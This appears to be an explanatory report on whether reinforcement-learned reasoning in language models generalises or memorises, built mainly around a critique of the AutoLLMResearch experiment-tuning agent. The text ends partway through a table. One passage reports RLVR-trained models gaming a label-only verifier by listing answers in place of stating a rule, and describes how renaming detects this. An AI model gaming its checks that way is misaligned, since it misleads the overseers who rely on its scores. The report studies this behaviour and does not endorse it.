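# Whether reinforcement-learned reasoning in language models learns transferable principles or memorises fixed answers

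## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. The program writes by drawing one token after another according to these probabilities. Since 2024, many developers have trained such models to write at some length before they answer, for instance to work through a sum or weigh which experiment to run next. This preliminary text is called the reasoning trace.

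Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, and its scores rise, but it is less clear what the model has learned. It may have learned a principle, which is a rule that uses the features of a new case to give the right choice, even when the case is unlike those in training. Or it may have memorised answers, which are outputs tied to particular training cases that it repeats whether or not they fit. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) posed the question in nearly these words, and its title gives one answer. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) claimed that an agent had learned principles rather than memorised settings when it trained on cheap machine-learning experiments and then chose settings for expensive ones.

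### How a model learns to reason

The first stage is pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. The resulting model completes text and does little else. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, prompts one such model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Researchers usually call a model at this stage the base model. In this report, the term means whatever model a study started from, before the training under study.

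Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on chosen examples, each a question followed by a good answer. For reasoning models, the answer includes a worked trace, often written by a stronger model. The model learns by imitating each example token by token.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, so the model has no example answers to copy. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must add up the primes below 20, and a script extracts the final number from the response and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the program must pass. Training then shifts the model towards the answers that passed and repeats the process, often on the same problems. Ordinary SFT makes one or two passes over its data, whereas RLVR,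 according to Lambert, may make hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set. That much repetition gives the model many chances to memorise answers, though Lambert also reports improvement on questions, and in some subjects, that were not in the training data.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) runs the whole training sequence at small scale, using chess. The model is pretrained on 54 billion tokens of human games played online, then goes through SFT, and then RLVR on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move matches the solution. No board position appears in more than one of the pretraining, post-training and test sets, a separation that outsiders can seldom confirm for a commercial model.

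### One training step with numbers

The commonest RLVR algorithm in the studies that follow is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It scores each sampled answer against the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model samples four answers to a problem and only the first is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, the measure of spread, is about 0.43. Each answer receives an advantage:

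advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update makes every token of the right answer more probable and every token of the three wrong ones less so, in proportion to these numbers. A clip and a penalty keep the update small. The clip limits the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability at the time of sampling. With a clip range of 0.2, there is no further gain from raising the probability of a token in the right answer once it reaches 1.2 times its earlier value. The penalty, which many recent reasoning runs leave out, is for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model.

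If three answers had been right and one wrong, the right ones would have received +0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer outcome always carries the larger weight. When all four rewards are equal, there is nothing to compare. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes almost nothing to the update, even if every answer was wrong. Developers therefore often keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

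In this standard form, the check covers only the final answer, and all the tokens leading up to it share one advantage. A sound derivation, a lucky guess and a recalled result therefore get the same credit if they end in the same number. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in tasks that describe some trains and ask for a rule that picks out the eastbound ones, such as "it carries a red car". A checker that only compares labels also accepts a bare list of the eastbound trains. Models with RLVR training, among them GPT-5 and Olmo 3, sometimes gave such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the study classes as models without RLVR training, never did. Renaming the trains reveals which answers are lists, because only a rule still picks out the eastbound trains afterwards.

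Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model with different checkers. Under the label-only checker, a gap between the scores with old and new names opened mid-training and kept widening. Under the checker that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. The evidence comes from a single family of logic puzzles, and the lists copy labels from the prompt, not from the training data. Still, the paired runs are good evidence that the habit came from the reward.

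### Four things a model may have acquired

An invented example helps to keep the possibilities apart. A machine that lifts loads has a dial with settings 1, 2 and 4. In training the loads weigh between 16 and 24 kg, and setting 2 is always best. A model that has learned to choose 2 may have acquired any of the following:

- a stored answer: "choose 2";
- a shortcut, which is a surface pattern that agrees with the right rule on the training cases only: "choose the middle setting";
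- a conditional rule, which reads a feature of the case: "choose the setting nearest to a tenth of the load in kilograms";
- a search procedure: "try a setting, look at the result, and move towards whatever worked better".

On the training dial all four end at 2. The table adds three new dials.

| Dial | Best | Stored answer | Shortcut | Conditional rule | Search procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
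| Settings 1, 2, 4; load about 20 kg (training) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, after trials |
| Settings 3, 6, 12; load 60 kg | 6 | no such setting | 6 | 6 | 6, after trials |
| Settings 2, 4, 5, 6, 9; load 60 kg | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6, after trials |
| Same settings and load; a worn spring that the description omits | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4, after trials |

A model that picks 6 on the dial with settings 3, 6 and 12 has passed a test on options it never saw, which rules out only the stored answer. A researcher could in good faith report this success as evidence that the model learned the rule about loads, but the shortcut of picking the middle setting would explain it equally well. The five-setting dial is needed to separate the two, because only cases where the explanations predict different choices can show which one the model is using.

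The conditional rule and the search procedure differ in two ways. The rule gives 6 at the first attempt, while the search has to see results first, so withholding or scrambling the results severely impairs only the search. On the machine with the worn spring, the rule still gives 6 although 4 is now best. This is over-extrapolation, the extension of a trend past the range or conditions in which it holds. A capable agent would use a rule for the first guess and a search to correct it. Reinforcement learning (RL) does not automatically produce the search procedure. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* that agents with ordinary RL training often adapt poorly from trial and error, and they propose training across successive episodes so that early exploration improves later performance.

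### Regret

Studies of this kind usually score a choice by its regret, the gap between the result obtained and the best result, scaled so that 0 is the best available and 1 the worst:

regret = (best result − result obtained) / (best result − worst result)

If setting 2 on the training dial lifts 90 loads an hour, setting 1 lifts 60 and setting 4 lifts 40, then choosing setting 1 has a regret of (90 − 60)/(90 − 40), or 0.6. When there are several trials, regret can be calculated from the best trial alone or averaged over all of them. A search that tries 4, then 1, then 2 has a regret of 0 by the first method and about 0.53 by the second. Averaging therefore raises the regret of a search procedure that tries worse settings before finding the best one, but not of one that starts with the best setting because of a lucky prior belief.

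*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) uses the averaged form, and its results illustrate the dial example with real models. In one scenario, a model repeatedly chooses among three fields with different yields. When the best field was named "Productive Grassland" and the worst "Arid Desert", OLMo-3.1-32B had a regret of 0.01. When those two names were swapped, its regret was 0.97, close to the worst possible. UCB1, a classical search algorithm that uses only the numbers, scored 0.15 under both namings, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. OLMo was hardly searching, but it would have looked like the best searcher of the three if tested only with the helpful names.

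### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model trained on and those it faces in a test. Test cases that resemble the training cases are in-distribution; those that differ from them in a stated way are out-of-distribution (OOD). The label OOD alone does not say what changed, and five kinds of change recur in the evidence:

- New options. The old settings disappear and others take their place. For experiments, where one full choice of settings is a configuration, this is a configuration-space shift.
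- A moved optimum. The options stay, but the best one is now elsewhere, as with the worn spring. The map from each configuration to its result is the optimisation landscape, hence the name landscape shift.
- A changed rule. The instructions alter what counts as correct, as when a card game values a king at 13 instead of 10.
- A harder instance. The task is of the same kind but longer or more involved, say three dials that affect one another.
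- A different subject. Training used mathematics, for example, and the test uses law.

A model may handle one of these changes and fail on another. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) compared published benchmarks and ran small grid-world experiments. The ranking of methods depended on which part of the task changed, and no method came first under every change. They conclude that a claim of robustness should name the changes it is based on. Many tests also change several things at once (the five-setting dial adds both new options and a heavier load), so it is hard to tell what caused a failure.

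### Why good held-out scores do not settle it

The usual way to check for memorising is to hold back some cases at random and test the model on those. This catches a model that has only stored individual training items, but not one that has learned the rule "choose 2", because 2 is also the right answer for every held-out dial from the same source.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear in any corner, because it had learned the location and ignored the shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since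 the moons were smaller.

The ambiguity also occurs outside toy examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) varied arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, in working systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The resulting models scored alike on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them, because training had left the choice between solutions to chance.

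Failure under a shift needs equal care, because the model may have learned a reasonable rule that happens to be wrong. If all the training loads are near 20 kg, the data fit "a tenth of the load" but also many other rules that give 2, and a model that gets the 60 kg dial wrong may have learned one of those. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, therefore requires that the examples a model sees be sufficient to recover the rule under test. It also limits the number of attempts, so that a model gains little by trying everything, and scores separately whether the model can state the rule. The strongest model trailed people by 13% on efficient success and by 30% on stating the rule, so the ability to act on a rule can differ from the ability to state it.

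### Two ends of a range

Trained models rarely learn only principles or only memorised answers. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, found signs of memorisation that varied from task to task and concluded that learning and memorisation form a spectrum. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined the internal components of models that had memorised noisy training examples. The components the models used to generalise on clean examples appeared to be a subset of those they used for memorised ones, which suggests that memorisation built on the general mechanisms rather than replacing them.

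A model could show the same mixture in the lifting machine example. It might return a stored answer of 2 for loads near 20 kg and interpolate sensibly up to 80 kg, yet go badly wrong at 300 kg. Asking which cases the behaviour holds for, and which of the five shifts break it, tells us more than calling it a principle or a memory.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Tests under a stated shift in conditions compare a model's choices directly, and experiments that scramble the feedback distinguish a search from a fixed belief. Synthetic tasks let researchers know in advance which strategies are possible. Audits look for test questions that leaked into training data, and repeated sampling from the base model shows whether it could already produce the answers that RLVR made common. Reasoning traces reveal the model's method only to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that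 they report what produced the answer.

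## Transfer from cheap to expensive experiments

Before training a language model, developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, the amount of data used in each update. They can try dozens of combinations on a small model, but a single run of a large one can take hundreds of GPU hours, so they usually experiment on small models and apply the results to large ones. Researchers call the small runs low-fidelity and the full-scale runs high-fidelity. Applying results across scales is risky because the best learning rate for a small run may be a poor one for a large run, and some settings exist at only one of the two scales.

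Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on cheap experiments, rewarding good choices, and then gave it between one and five trials at an expensive one. The expensive experiment replaces the options in two of the four tasks (a configuration-space shift) and moves the optimum in the other two (a landscape shift).

### Four tasks and a lookup table

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of trials, and a real training run for each would take too much compute. Guo and colleagues therefore built LLMConfig-Gym, a lookup table of finished experiments. The agent proposes a configuration, and the table returns the recorded result in under a second. The team reports that the stored runs took over a million GPU hours, nearly all of them from datasets that other groups had published. The team itself contributed about 4,000 GPU hours of GRPO runs.

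| Task | What the agent chooses | Training experiments | Test experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture (new options) | Width, depth, attention heads and other dimensions of a GPT-2-style model | GPT-M: widths 256, 512, 1024; 22 to 24 layers | GPT-L: widths 320, 640, 1280; 34 to 36 layers |
| Pretraining (moved optimum) | Learning rate, batch size | Nine: 60 to 537 million parameters, 2 to 8 billion tokens | Five: 215 to 537 million parameters, 20 to 100 billion tokens |
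| GRPO tuning (moved optimum) | Learning rate, batch size, weight of the drift penalty | Four: 256 questions each in chemistry, history, physics and mathematics | Four: 768 or 1,536 questions from one of two mathematics sets, GSM8K and DAPO |
| Data mixture (new options) | Proportions of 19 instruction datasets | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |

"Expensive" means something different in each row. Only the architecture and mixture tasks move to a larger model. The pretraining task increases the amount of data, and its test models are no bigger than the training ones. (The paper's text describes tests with up to 20 billion tokens, but its list of splits includes one with 80 billion and one with 100 billion.) The GRPO task uses the same 3-billion-parameter model throughout and changes the subject, the number of questions and, for most of the experiments, the number of passes over them.

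In the architecture task, the agent has to balance perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, against the amount of computation. The prompt rescales each so that the best value is 0 and the worst is 1, then adds them. Perplexity runs from 18.02 to 30.33 and computation from about 0.25 to 2.58 trillion operations, so an architecture with a perplexity of 22 and 1 trillion operations would score about 0.65, with about half from each. Some of the perplexities are predictions for untested architectures from a small neural network, so the agent is partly choosing architectures for which that network predicts low perplexity.

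How much this matters depends on how accurate the predictions are. Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues (2026), in *BoLT*, built a separate benchmark of expensive language-model tasks on the same principle and checked their predictors against held-out real runs. The rank correlation was 0.94 for fine-tuning settings on an 8-billion-parameter model, but between 0.76 and 0.84 for data mixtures. Predictors this accurate can separate good options from bad ones, but they are less reliable at ranking two good options.

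### What the agent reads before it chooses

In the architecture task, the prompt lists 20 complete architectures, and the agent must pick one without editing it. The mixture task works the same way with 16 mixtures. The pretraining task offers 120 combinations of 12 learning rates and 10 batch sizes, and the GRPO tuning task offers 18 combinations (3 × 3 × 2). Luck matters little only in the pretraining task, where five different random picks would include the single best option 4% of the time, compared with 25% for architectures, 31% for mixtures and 28% for GRPO tuning.

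The prompt also includes the number of trials left and instructions to propose five candidates, estimate how each would perform, and submit one. The agent then receives the result as text, with details such as the reward curve of a GRPO run, and starts its next trial.

The prompt includes the best configurations from lower-fidelity runs, which matters most for the question of whether the agent learns principles. One example asks for pretraining settings for a model with 215 million parameters. It shows the three best settings for a model of that size on 2 billion tokens, with learning rates of 0.0014 and 0.0020 and batch sizes of 64 and 128. It also shows the three best for a smaller model on 8 billion tokens, with learning rates from 0.0028 to 0.0055 and a batch size of 128. A newcomer to the subject could make a reasonable guess from these six settings. The agent therefore does not need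 to store the low-fidelity results in its parameters, but training has to teach it how to use them.

Knowledge from pretraining may also help. Guo and colleagues say they left out dataset names to prevent the model from recalling published results, but the printed GRPO prompt mentions GSM8K, one of the field's most widely discussed datasets.

### From paired experiments to reinforcement learning

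The training pipeline first sorts the experiments into low, medium and high fidelity. During training, the agent works on a medium-fidelity experiment with the best low-fidelity configurations in its prompt. At test time, the same setup moves up one level, so the agent works on a high-fidelity experiment with the best medium-fidelity configurations in its prompt.

Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning alone. The agent tended to settle on the best option in one region and never saw the better ones elsewhere, and in long episodes it stopped following the required format. They therefore added a round of supervised fine-tuning, which they call policy distillation, before reinforcement learning.

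The examples for this round come from the untrained model. It plays 20 episodes of each training experiment at various budgets, and Guo and colleagues keep the episodes that reach the best configuration. If all 20 miss it, they take the episode that came closest and cut it off at the last or second-to-last trial. They show the model the best configuration and instruct it to continue towards that answer. The old beginning and the new ending together form a training example. The published settings specify eight passes over the collection.

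These repaired episodes make any later claim about reasoning harder to support. A model already given the answer writes the closing argument, and the procedure checks the argument's conclusion but not its reasoning. The agent may learn how to reason towards good settings, or it may learn to write plausible arguments for the settings that performed best in training.

The next step is multi-turn GRPO, which works like GRPO for a single answer, except that each sample is an episode of up to five trials, with one reward for the whole episode. The update skips the tokens that came from the lookup table, since the agent did not choose them. The backbones are two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and all training fits on one machine with four GPUs.

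### A reward that counts every trial

The reward is the averaged form of regret with a minus sign. For a budget of T trials with results y₁ to y_T:

reward = −(T × best − sum of results) / (T × best − T × worst)

This holds only if the agent submits T different valid configurations. Any repeat or invalid submission makes the reward −1, the lowest possible value.

Suppose the best configuration in a GRPO task gives 80% accuracy, the worst gives 40%, and the budget is three trials. The table compares four invented episodes and treats them as one GRPO group.

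| Episode | Results | Reward | Regret of best trial | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs to the best | 60, 70, 80 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Good throughout, misses the best | 77, 76, 75 | −0.10 | 0.075 | +0.65 |
| Starts at the best, then tries others | 80, 78, 77 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Starts at the best, then repeats it | 80, 80, 78 | −1 | 0 | −1.70 |

In the first episode, the three results add up to 210 out of a maximum of 240, so the shortfall is 30 out of a possible 120, or 0.25. In the second episode, the model never finds the best setting but still earns a higher reward than in the first. This reward suits experiments where every trial is expensive, but it trains the model to make a strong first guess more than it trains it to search.

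In the fourth episode, the model found the best setting immediately but submitted it twice, so that episode receives by far the largest push, in the negative direction. When repeats and errors are common, much of what the model learns from reinforcement learning is to submit distinct, well-formed configurations.

At first, about 32% of episodes got a reward of −1 because the agent wrote an invalid configuration. A configuration for a deep model includes a list with one number per layer, and the agent sometimes wrote one number too many or closed a bracket wrongly. Guo and colleagues then changed the table so that it replaces an invalid configuration with the valid one that shares the longest run of characters with it. This gave the agent many more informative rewards, but sometimes rewarded it for a configuration slightly different from the one it had written.

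### Scores and ablations

Averaged over three runs, the trained agents had the lowest regret in every task and at every budget. On the architecture task, the 4-billion-parameter agent had a regret of about 0.01 with a budget of two or more trials, and it followed a similar trend on data mixtures. Every other method stayed above 0.2 on both tasks. The same agent also had the lowest regret on the pretraining and GRPO tasks, where language models that were only prompted stayed above 0.25 and the older meta-learning methods stayed above 0.3.

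The paper's text describes test regret as the gap between the best configuration found and the optimum, but the printed formula takes the largest gap among the trials, which would be the gap for the worst trial. Regret is also scaled between the best and worst results from any of the compared methods, so a regret of 0 means that no other compared method did better. The true optimum in the table could still be higher.

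An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The table gives average regret and two measures of whether the agent followed instructions.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Average regret | Successful submissions | Distinct configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.247 | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.190 | 97.9% | 94.7% |
| Distillation only | 0.144 | 97.0% | 96.1% |
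| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.035 | 98.6% | 98.2% |

Nearly a fifth of the base model's trials failed because of malformed calls, so some of the improvement over 0.247 comes from making valid calls. This cannot explain the gain in the last row, however. Distillation alone had already raised successful submissions to 97%, and reinforcement learning then cut the remaining regret by three quarters while raising that rate by less than two points. Reinforcement learning must therefore have changed which configurations the agent picked.

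Reinforcement learning helps much less without distillation. Applied directly to the base model, it lowered regret by 23%, while distillation alone lowered it by 42%. This fits poorly with the title of Chu and colleagues' paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, because the test experiments all involve a shift from training, and the fine-tuned agent handled them better than the agent trained only with reinforcement learning. However, the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two methods, because the fine-tuning examples were mostly or partly the model's own successes, and imitating samples that scored well is already a crude way of learning from reward.

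Guo and colleagues also tested the base model with less information. Its regret rose from 0.247 to 0.302 without the lower-fidelity results in the prompt, and to 0.281 without the descriptive text. Including the lower-fidelity results therefore reduced regret by 0.055, almost the same as the reduction from reinforcement learning alone (0.057). They do not report the same test for the fully trained agent, where it would be most informative. If that agent still did well without the lower-fidelity results, its parameters would have to contain something general.

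Guo and colleagues estimate that their method would use 3.6 times less GPU time over 30 tasks than starting from scratch on each. They had far fewer than 30 test tasks, so they extrapolated from the average GPU time of those they had. They also give a formula for how many new tasks it takes to recover the GPU time spent on the training tasks. It divides the total number of cheap training runs by the saving per new task, which is the number of expensive runs saved times the ratio of an expensive run's GPU time to a cheap run's. With 9 training tasks of 120 cheap runs each, 10 expensive runs saved per new task and a ratio of 10, the method would save GPU time overall from the eleventh new task.

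### The baselines

Three of the competitors, FSBO, MetaBO and NAP, build on Bayesian optimisation. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the result of every untried configuration, with a margin of uncertainty. An acquisition function then uses these predictions to score how worthwhile each trial would be, and the optimiser runs the trial with the highest score. An ordinary optimiser starts from scratch on each new problem, whereas meta-learning versions first train on earlier problems. FSBO learns the surrogate from them, while MetaBO keeps a conventional surrogate and learns the acquisition function.

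NAP, short for neural acquisition process, learns both at once. In *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes*, Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues (2023) trained it with reinforcement learning, the method used earlier for MetaBO. The comparison with Guo and colleagues' agent is therefore between two systems that learned from reward, a network that takes numbers as input and a language model that takes text.

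Maraval and colleagues state that their method, NAP, assumes the same options in every task and needs a new model for each search space. The architecture task breaks that assumption, since even the number of entries in a configuration changes with the number of layers. NAP's failure there confirms this stated limit and is weak evidence about whether the language model learned a principle.

According to Maraval and colleagues, NAP scores each candidate from the candidate's own features and the results so far, independently of the other candidates. It could therefore score a data mixture that was absent from its training data. This does not fit Guo and colleagues' stronger claim that such methods store fixed probabilities over a fixed list of configurations. In Maraval and colleagues' experiments, NAP also transferred to new problems within one search space. After training on 109 antigens,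 the molecules that antibodies attach to, it found good antibody sequences for 32 new antigens with lower regret than competing methods.

NAP is better suited to the pretraining and GRPO tasks, where the options stay largely the same, but it was short of data there. In their tests on tuning classifiers, Maraval and colleagues trained it on an average of about 80,000 results per search space. The four GRPO training experiments contain 72 results in total. A language model has a real practical advantage with so few results because its pretraining text included a great deal about learning rates, but this advantage does not come from reinforcement learning.

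NAP's reward is also harder to learn from on short episodes. It tracks the best result so far, so a trial adds new information only when it beats all the earlier ones. For random trials, the expected number of improvements grows with the logarithm of the number of trials. With five trials it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3. Guo and colleagues' reward, by contrast, gives every trial some weight.

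OptFormer would have been a more natural comparison. It is a transformer trained on tuning problems with many different search spaces, and it takes the names and descriptions of the settings as input, which helps it generalise across tasks. Guo and colleagues list it in their overview of earlier methods but do not use it as a baseline.

The trained agent was also compared with three reasoning models from 2025: o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-5. These models ran within AgentHPO, which *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes as a prompting framework that reads a task description, proposes configurations and refines them from past trials. Guo and colleagues class the three models among the methods that start each experiment from scratch, which suggests that the models did not receive the lower-fidelity results. If so, the comparison does not separate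 the effect of training from the effect of having those results. The base model, with the lower-fidelity results in its prompt and no additional training, had an average regret of 0.247, about the same as the much larger models. GPT-5 with the same prompt as the trained agent would have been a more informative baseline.

### Two stress tests

Guo and colleagues then made the training experiments worse on purpose and compared their agent with NAP.

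In the mixture task they kept about 20% of the training experiments, then about 40%, then all of them, and used the same test each time. The agent had lower regret than NAP at each level. Its regret also fell much more steeply as experiments were added, which they take as a sign that NAP memorises while the agent extrapolates. But the steep fall also means that the agent was considerably worse when the training mixtures covered little of the space. An agent that had learned a simple rule about mixtures might need only a few examples. The curve looks more like that of an agent that interpolates between mixtures it knows to be good and improves with every added example.

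The other test used GRPO tuning with misleading training experiments. At the harshest level, the agent trained only on experiments whose best configuration was the worst one at test time, for instance a learning rate of 0.00001. NAP's regret rose to about 0.43, and the agent did better but also degraded clearly. At the next level, Guo and colleagues added training experiments that were not misleading, and the agent recovered quickly. With the normal training set, the agent's regret was about 0.02 and NAP's was about 0.08.

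They conclude that the agent's strategy "remains robust even when training and testing optimal regions diverge". Only the harshest level fully tests this claim, and the agent was not robust at that level. Performance recovered after some of the training evidence pointed the right way again. A poor first trial would be excusable, since no learner can foresee a reversal that nothing in its experience hints at. But the agent had up to five trials on a grid of 18, and an effective search would try a lower learning rate after one bad result at a high one. The degradation suggests that the agent relies mainly on its expectations and only weakly on what it observes, although the test was not designed to separate the two.

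NAP's regret of 0.08 is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the meta-learning methods stay above 0.3 on the pretraining and GRPO tasks. The two figures may refer to different budgets. If 0.08 is representative, the agent beats a numerical method on this task by 0.06 in regret.

### From low regret to principles

Guo and colleagues describe their finding as "transferable principles rather than memorizing fixed configurations". The evidence against memorization is strong in one case, the architecture test. The widths of 256, 512 and 1024 do not exist in that test, so the agent cannot be repeating a stored architecture. On the pretraining and GRPO tasks, a Top-K baseline that reuses the best training configurations did worse than the agent, so copying them is not enough there.

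Even with stored answers ruled out, the agent could still be using a shortcut. Each old width has an obvious counterpart among 320, 640 and 1280 (smallest, middle, largest), as on the lifting machine's dial of 3, 6 and 12. An agent could therefore choose 640 by picking the middle width, or the one nearest to the previous best, without weighing perplexity against computation. The agent does choose 640 in the paper's worked example, and only comparing its stated reasons with its choices could show more about how it decided. A menu with five widths, or one where the best width was the smallest or largest, would have tested whether the agent was weighing the two or using a shortcut.

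Simple heuristics could also score competitively on the pretraining task. The prompt shows the best learning rates for other model sizes and amounts of data, and a few lines of code could average them and choose the nearest setting on the grid. Guo and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the agent's score requires reasoning beyond interpolating between the numbers in the prompt.

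There are only five test environments for pretraining, four for GRPO tuning, and one each for architectures and mixtures. The GRPO tests cover two mathematics datasets at two sizes, and if all four have similar optima, an agent that always preferred a low learning rate would do well on every one. Averaging over three runs shows how much the agent's sampling varies, but not how well the agent would do on a new pretraining setup or dataset.

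The test scores may also have influenced the choice of model. The published training script uses the test file as its validation data, and every five steps it evaluates the model on that file and saves a copy. This is a problem only if the copy with the best test score was picked, which would make the reported regret too low. With only eleven environments, the effect could be noticeable.

Guo and colleagues offer the training curves as further evidence. Reward rose gradually while test regret fell. The fall in test regret is evidence of transfer. But reward would also rise gradually if the model were strengthening a stored answer a little with each update, so the gradual rise is not evidence against memorising.

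The study provides good evidence that training changed the agent's choices in a way that carried over to larger or longer runs, but weaker evidence that a learned principle was responsible. The effect needed supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and it has appeared only in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A much stronger model might already make good use of results from smaller or shorter runs when given them in a prompt, which would leave less for the training to add.

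### Other work on the same jump

The paper claims to be the first to automate the configuration of expensive language-model experiments. That is fair for a trained agent that reasons in text, but several groups had already used numerical methods to apply results from cheap runs to expensive ones. *DoReMi* (2023) finds data mixtures on small models and uses them to train models 30 times larger, which made training on a standard text collection 2.6 times faster. *Data Mixture Optimization* (NeurIPS 2025) chooses model size and training length along with the mixture, so that cheap runs inform the decision about expensive ones. Its simulator is based on 472 pretraining runs.

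The closest precedent is *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), the work behind the mixture task. It applied Bayesian optimisation to data mixtures, and one version, tested on Qwen2.5-7B, schedules runs at several fidelities. Chen and colleagues reported finding the best mixture more than 500% faster than recent alternatives in their largest experiments. They also released the 460 runs, which took over 13,000 GPU hours, that Guo and colleagues later put into their lookup table. The agent therefore learned from their data, but no one has compared it with their method. That comparison would be a harder test than the one with NAP, because a multi-fidelity optimiser is designed to use results from lower-fidelity runs.

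*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a numerical alternative for tuning GRPO. The search uses a much smaller stand-in model and short runs. A Gaussian process, a common type of surrogate model, chooses both the next configuration and how long to train it.

Independent benchmarks could settle some of this. *BoLT* includes a problem in which results from a 4-billion-parameter model guide the tuning of an 8-billion-parameter one, which is close to the situation Guo and colleagues have in mind. Chew and colleagues found that Bayesian methods generally beat the other numerical methods they tried, but no method was best on every task, and on some problems all of them stayed far from the optimum. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on 30 machine-learning tasks in which the agent sees a baseline run and then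 adjusts the settings several times. Current agents improved on the baselines but had trouble steadily refining their settings from trial to trial.

No independent replication or published critique of AutoLLMResearch appears to have come out by early December 2026. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) automates such choices differently. It uses a team of agents to monitor a reinforcement-learning run and change its settings during the run, so they can correct a bad choice instead of having to predict a good one. In one run, the agents proposed 131 changes and deployed 20, all of which refined the existing recipe. Three proposals would have redesigned the learning rule, but none was deployed.

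## Checking the agent's stated rules against its choices

Low regret shows that the agent chose well but not how it decided. Guo and colleagues therefore also examined its reasoning traces before training, during training and on the test experiments. They describe two cases at length, one about the width of a model and one about its learning rate, and conclude from both that the agent learned principles. A trace may leave out what produced a choice, but it usually contains a rule, and a reader can compare what that rule implies with what the agent did and with what simpler explanations predict.

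### The width of a model

A model's width (called the embedding dimension in the prompts) is the number of values that represent each token. A wider model usually predicts text better but needs more computation. The architecture task rescales prediction error and computation and adds them together, so lower totals are better.

Before training, the agent thinks mainly about computation and takes the narrowest width available. After training, it takes the middle one.

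| | Training experiment (widths 256, 512, 1024) | Test experiment (widths 320, 640, 1280) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 256, score 0.7313 | 320, score 0.9464 |
| Trained agent | 512, score 0.7169 | 640, score 0.6627 |

Guo and colleagues call the learned rule "balance extremes". The improvement on the test is 30% of the score (a caption in the paper mislabels it as regret, which is a different quantity). On the training experiment, the same change improved the score by only 0.014. Because the narrow model was nearly as good there, this example gave the agent little reason to avoid extremes, although doing so greatly improved its score on the test.

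The scoring formula helps to explain why the middle does well. The architecture that uses the least computation scores 0 for computation and, if it is also the worst at predicting text, 1 for perplexity, for a total of 1. The one that uses the most computation also totals about 1, for the opposite reasons. An architecture in between totals less than 1 whenever early increases in width help more than later ones. The middle of the menu therefore tends to score best whatever the widths are, so the shortcut of picking the middle width would succeed on both menus.

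The agent starts the test trace from the old answer, noting that the previous best configurations had a width of 512, "which is not present here", and that 640 and 1280 are higher. It then reasons that more width and more layers mean more computation, so a width of 640 with 35 or 36 layers might be better. That doesn't follow, because more computation makes the score worse. The agent next looks for a model that is neither too big nor too small among the options near 640, and submits one with 34 layers, the smallest depth on offer. Yet Guo and colleagues list balanced depth as part of the principle, and the agent had just favoured the other two depths. The agent had to choose a complete architecture from the menu, so it may have had good reasons to accept 34 layers, but the published part of the trace doesn't include any.

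The opening of the trace best fits the shortcut of choosing the width closest to the previous best, 512. This shortcut also leads to 640, because 640 is 128 away from 512 and 320 is 192 away.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Changing the weights in the scoring formula would show whether the agent balances perplexity against computation. The table uses invented values for three architectures.

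| Width | Perplexity part | Computation part | Equal weights | Computation counts triple | Perplexity counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
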